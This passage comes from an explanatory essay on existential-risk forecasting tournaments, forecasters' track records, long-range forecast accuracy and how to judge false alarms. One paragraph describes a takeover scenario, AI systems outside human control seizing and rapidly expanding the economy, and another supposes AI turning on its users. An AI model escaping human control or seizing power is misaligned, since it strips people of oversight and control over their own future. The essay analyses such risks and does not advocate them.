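The participants in the 2023 project were divided in this way. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how likely world output was to grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The lowest answer in the concerned group was higher than the highest among the skeptics, and few other questions separated the groups so completely. Yet ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting to be less worried.

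One of that majority reasoned that if humanity had lived through a year of such growth, AI far beyond human ability had probably arrived and not killed everyone. This participant had put the risk at 35% and would lower it to "maybe 25%". In this reasoning, the growth figures mainly indicate when powerful AI arrived, and humanity's survival is the reason to lower the estimate. For the median concerned participant, the question was worth about 9% of the maximum, more than any question that resolves by 2030. It was also among the most divergent, meaning that learning the answer would be expected to leave a typical pair further apart.

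Definitions also affect how these questions resolve. The project's question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so it could have resolved as "no fast growth" even if AI systems had seized the economy and were expanding it at enormous speed. Greenblatt expects most AI takeovers to look like that. The 2026 bet relies on official US statistics and counts only humans in the population, so its outcome after such a takeover would depend on what the statistical agency published, if it was still publishing.

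## What forecasters' track records show about their long-run estimates

Observers can also use questions that resolve early to find out who forecasts well. If the people with the best records on such questions tended to agree about the risk by 2100, that would be a reason to prefer their estimate, even if the questions had nothing to do with catastrophe. The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped to compare forecasters' records with their long-run estimates in this way, and the Forecasting Research Institute released the first results in September 2025.

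### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

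Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend. The gain is relevant to 2100 because the tournament's headline risk estimates are also medians. But a median cancels out only the errors that differ from person to person, and on AI most participants erred in the same direction. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

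| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

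Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the experts' were closer. If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. They clearly aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would explain all of them. The olympiad result alone gives a ratio of just under 4 to 1, which would raise an observer's confidence in the experts' view of AI progress from 50% to 79%.

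However, these results concern the pace of AI progress, not its dangers. Even on pace, the record is less one-sided than the table suggests. The skeptics in the 2023 project, most of them superforecasters, did better than the concerned group on whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. An overall score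 hides this difference, and someone interested in AI risk might reasonably give the AI questions more weight.

### What a correlation near zero can exclude

The researchers then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, the people who forecast best over three years have not given noticeably higher or lower estimates of these risks than those who forecast worst.

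How strong a correlation this result can rule out depends on the number of people scored. Even if all 169 participants had usable scores, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. The margin would be about 0.21 for the 89 superforecasters alone and about 0.36 for 30 AI experts. The result therefore counts against a strong connection between accuracy and worry in the tournament as a whole, but a modest one remains possible. Among the AI experts, a fairly large one would remain possible.

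Luck also makes any real correlation between skill and risk estimates look weaker. A score on 38 questions, several of which have outcomes with common causes, is only a rough measure of a person's skill. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 would show up as only 0.15. The participants were also much more alike in skill than people in general, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

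The choice of questions may matter even more. Karger and colleagues warned in 2022 that questions that resolve quickly often have doubtful relevance to long-run risk. They recommended sets of early indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another. The price of hydrogen does not correlate strongly with AI risk, and four measures of language models' abilities probably correlate too strongly with one another.

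The null result still weakens one argument for the lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but this would be stronger evidence if the participants who were best at predicting events had also given lower estimates.

A second test produced a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

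The forecasters' median predictions for 2025 were good on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected AI to score 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the best score on a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when it was 82%. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. Yet forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

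One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects advanced AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. According to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between them is over how far benchmarks measure progress towards machines that can replace human workers. Two such people could earn identical forecasting scores every year until one of them turned out to be badly wrong. The survey provides little evidence about skeptics of AI risk, though, because so few of them took part.

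### Why quiet years flatter low forecasts

A forecaster who gives every disaster a probability of zero has a perfect score until the first disaster. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the general point that even a perfect record is unimpressive on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The no-change rule did well in the tournament partly because unlikely events didn't happen. It would also put the risk of human extinction at zero every year, but its success on 38 other questions would persuade few people to accept that figure.

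Suppose two people answer the same long list of independent questions about rare events. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. Each time nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, in favour of the lower forecast. Each time an event happens, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the higher one, which cancels out about 254 quiet questions. It takes 326 questions with no events at all to make an observer who began at even odds 95% confident in the lower forecast. A few events in those 326 questions would change the verdict completely:

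| Events in 326 questions | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 for the 0.1% forecaster |
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 for the 0.1% forecaster |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |
| 3 | 54 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |

A test designed in advance should have a low chance of error whichever forecaster is right. With about 630 questions, choosing the 1% forecaster if at least three events happen keeps that chance below 5% in both cases.

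The tournament's groups would be harder to tell apart. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% and 0.01%. At those probabilities, it would take about 865 questions on which the forecasted event didn't happen to become 95% confident in the lower forecast. With the groups' figures for extinction, it would take nearly 15,000. The whole tournament had 172 questions, many of them about ordinary trends.

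The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. A hundred questions about whether particular countries will suffer a nuclear attack might all depend on the same crisis. And a forecaster who has judged the risk of dam failures and volcanic eruptions well might still be poor at judging the risk from AI.

Karger and colleagues suggest giving forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they can learn to estimate probabilities below 1%. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times and count how often the disaster happens, instead of relying on a single history. But they would need to show that skill in the simulation carries over to the real world, which is hard to check because disasters are rare.

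### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Using a short-range record as a guide to 2100 assumes that forecasting skill lasts over longer periods, and there is little evidence on whether it does. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little from most of them. Some were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters had stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting rule to compare their results with.

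Superforecasters got their name from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran with colleagues. Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's questions looked one to six months ahead. The 2022 tournament's questions about 2100 looked 78 years ahead, more than 150 times as far as a six-month question.

The best long-range test comes from older forecasts that Tetlock had collected. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

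| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but they still had some accuracy at 25 years. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to countries that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On questions about borders, the specialists did no better than the others over any period. Tetlock and colleagues also found that averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which is some support for using medians on long-run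 questions.

This is good evidence that people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose to ask about things that change slowly and have known causes. On nuclear weapons, the correct answer was yes for only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Forecasters who believed a risk was 4% or 0.01% would both have rounded down to zero, so the study can't show whether anyone is good at judging very small probabilities.

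*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the tournament's long-range answers to opinion polls. That comparison would be too dismissive of the nuclear specialists, whose opinions proved informative after 25 years. But nobody has a comparable record on extinction by 2100 that could be used to rebut the comparison.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The averages were:

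| By | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the specialists got the better scores. Their average Brier score for the 25-year forecasts was 0.02, and the others' was 0.07. Treating the averages in the table as two rival forecasts gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09, even though the gap in scores looks like a large difference in skill. An observer who began at even odds would now have 52% confidence in the specialists' figures.

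The specialists' better record is not a reason to lower estimates for the rest of the century either, because they had expected fewer nuclear attacks than the others in the first 25 years but nearly as many over the full hundred. Given no attack by 2022, the specialists' averages imply a 33% chance of one by 2097, and the others' imply 29%. The four-point gap is much smaller than the spread of opinion within each group, so it does not show that better forecasters are more worried.

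Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single attack between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions, worse than the others' 0.73. They recommend the log score for forecasts of cataclysms because it penalizes very low estimates more heavily when the event happens. If a disaster occurs, forecasters who said 0.1% and 1% get nearly equal Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.980, but their log penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. The log score gives forecasters a reason to take small probabilities seriously, but it can't get more information out of years in which nothing happens.

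### When a warning turns out to be a false alarm

In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, released in audio by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander argues against concluding that a warning of disaster will probably come to nothing because earlier ones did. Many people judge those who give such warnings by this different kind of track record. In his example, a doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

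Alexander concludes that it isn't a failed prediction to say that something bound to happen eventually might happen now. To see how far this is right, suppose the doctor starts with a 40% probability that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg, and a 15% probability for each of the four doses that it will be the first one strong enough to kill:

| Highest dose survived | Chance that the next dose kills | Chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg |
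|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 40% |
| 100 mg | 18% | 47% |
| 250 mg | 21% | 57% |
| 500 mg | 27% | 73% |

The patient is right that every safe dose is evidence that the drug is harmless. The doctor is also right to worry more about each new dose than about the last, because the same 15 percentage points are a growing share of the remaining possibilities. If the doctor had thought the harm would most likely appear at low doses, the middle column could have fallen instead.

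Alexander's conclusion goes too far if people apply it to events that may never happen. Every drug is poisonous at some dose, but people disagree about whether AI has a comparable threshold. Someone who warns that each new generation of AI might be the dangerous one should, after each safe release, think it at least slightly more likely that no such threshold exists. The size of that change depends on the probability of disaster they had given for that release, and if they had said 1%, their view should barely change.

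A count of false alarms means little without the probabilities attached to the warnings. If someone gives ten independent warnings of a 10% risk and is exactly right about the risks, there is a 35% chance that none of the events will happen. For ten warnings of a 50% risk, the chance is about one in a thousand. A hundred failed warnings at 10% would damage the forecaster's credibility much more than ten, because the chance of that happening to an accurate forecaster is about one in 38,000. Many public warnings give no number, so critics can treat them as confident predictions, and the people who issued them can say afterwards that they had only called for caution.

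A failed warning should change little except the expected date if its author had spread the risk over many years or tied it to an invention that hasn't arrived.

A failed prediction counts against the method behind it if the method implied that the event was likely. Suppose several people use the same theory to predict that AI will turn on its users once it can do a certain kind of work. If AI becomes able to do that work and doesn't turn on its users, observers should trust the theory less, even when someone who never made a public prediction uses it. Russell's 1950 warning failed in this way, because his list of possible outcomes left out how the century ended. A failed prediction from one theory is only weak evidence against a warning based on another.

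Forecasters lose credibility when they make confident predictions from several different theories and all of them fail, or when they keep postponing a disaster without becoming less sure of it. A critic's list of failed AI warnings may combine many authors, some of whom disagreed with one another, so it would be unfair to hold one person responsible for the whole list. It would also be a mistake to count a warning as a false alarm if people acted on it, since a patient who refuses a drug because a doctor warned it would be fatal may survive even if the doctor was right.

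The evidence is weak that experts' professional interest in making their subject seem urgent leads them to raise more false alarms. When nuclear specialists in Tetlock and colleagues' study gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong in 15 of 66 forecasts, or 23%. The other forecasters were wrong in 37 of 83 such forecasts, or 45%. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons on average over 25 years, the specialists by 4 percentage points and the others by 6. Border specialists slightly underestimated how often borders would change. These counts include many forecasts about the same few countries, so they can't establish how often experts raise false alarms, and they don't cover warnings of anything like extinction.

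### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would raise an observer's confidence in the experts' forecast from 50% to 90%, while a no would lower it to 48%. This question depends on Bostrom's judgement, but others rely on public statistics, including US spending on computing research, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and the labour force participation rate in OECD countries.

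When the groups gave similar forecasts, the outcome can't show which group was more accurate. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. The institute will also track whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties.

Comparing the same person's answers over different time spans will be more useful. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be about eight years old by then, compared with at most three years for the first 38. If people who did well by 2025 also do well on the 2030 questions, it will be more reasonable to expect some of their skill to last beyond 2030. If they don't, their early scores will be little reason to defer to them on questions about 2100.

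The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead have different views about long-run risk. As more questions resolve, each person's score will depend less on luck. But there will still be only 169 participants, so the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.15 even if everyone's accuracy were measured perfectly.
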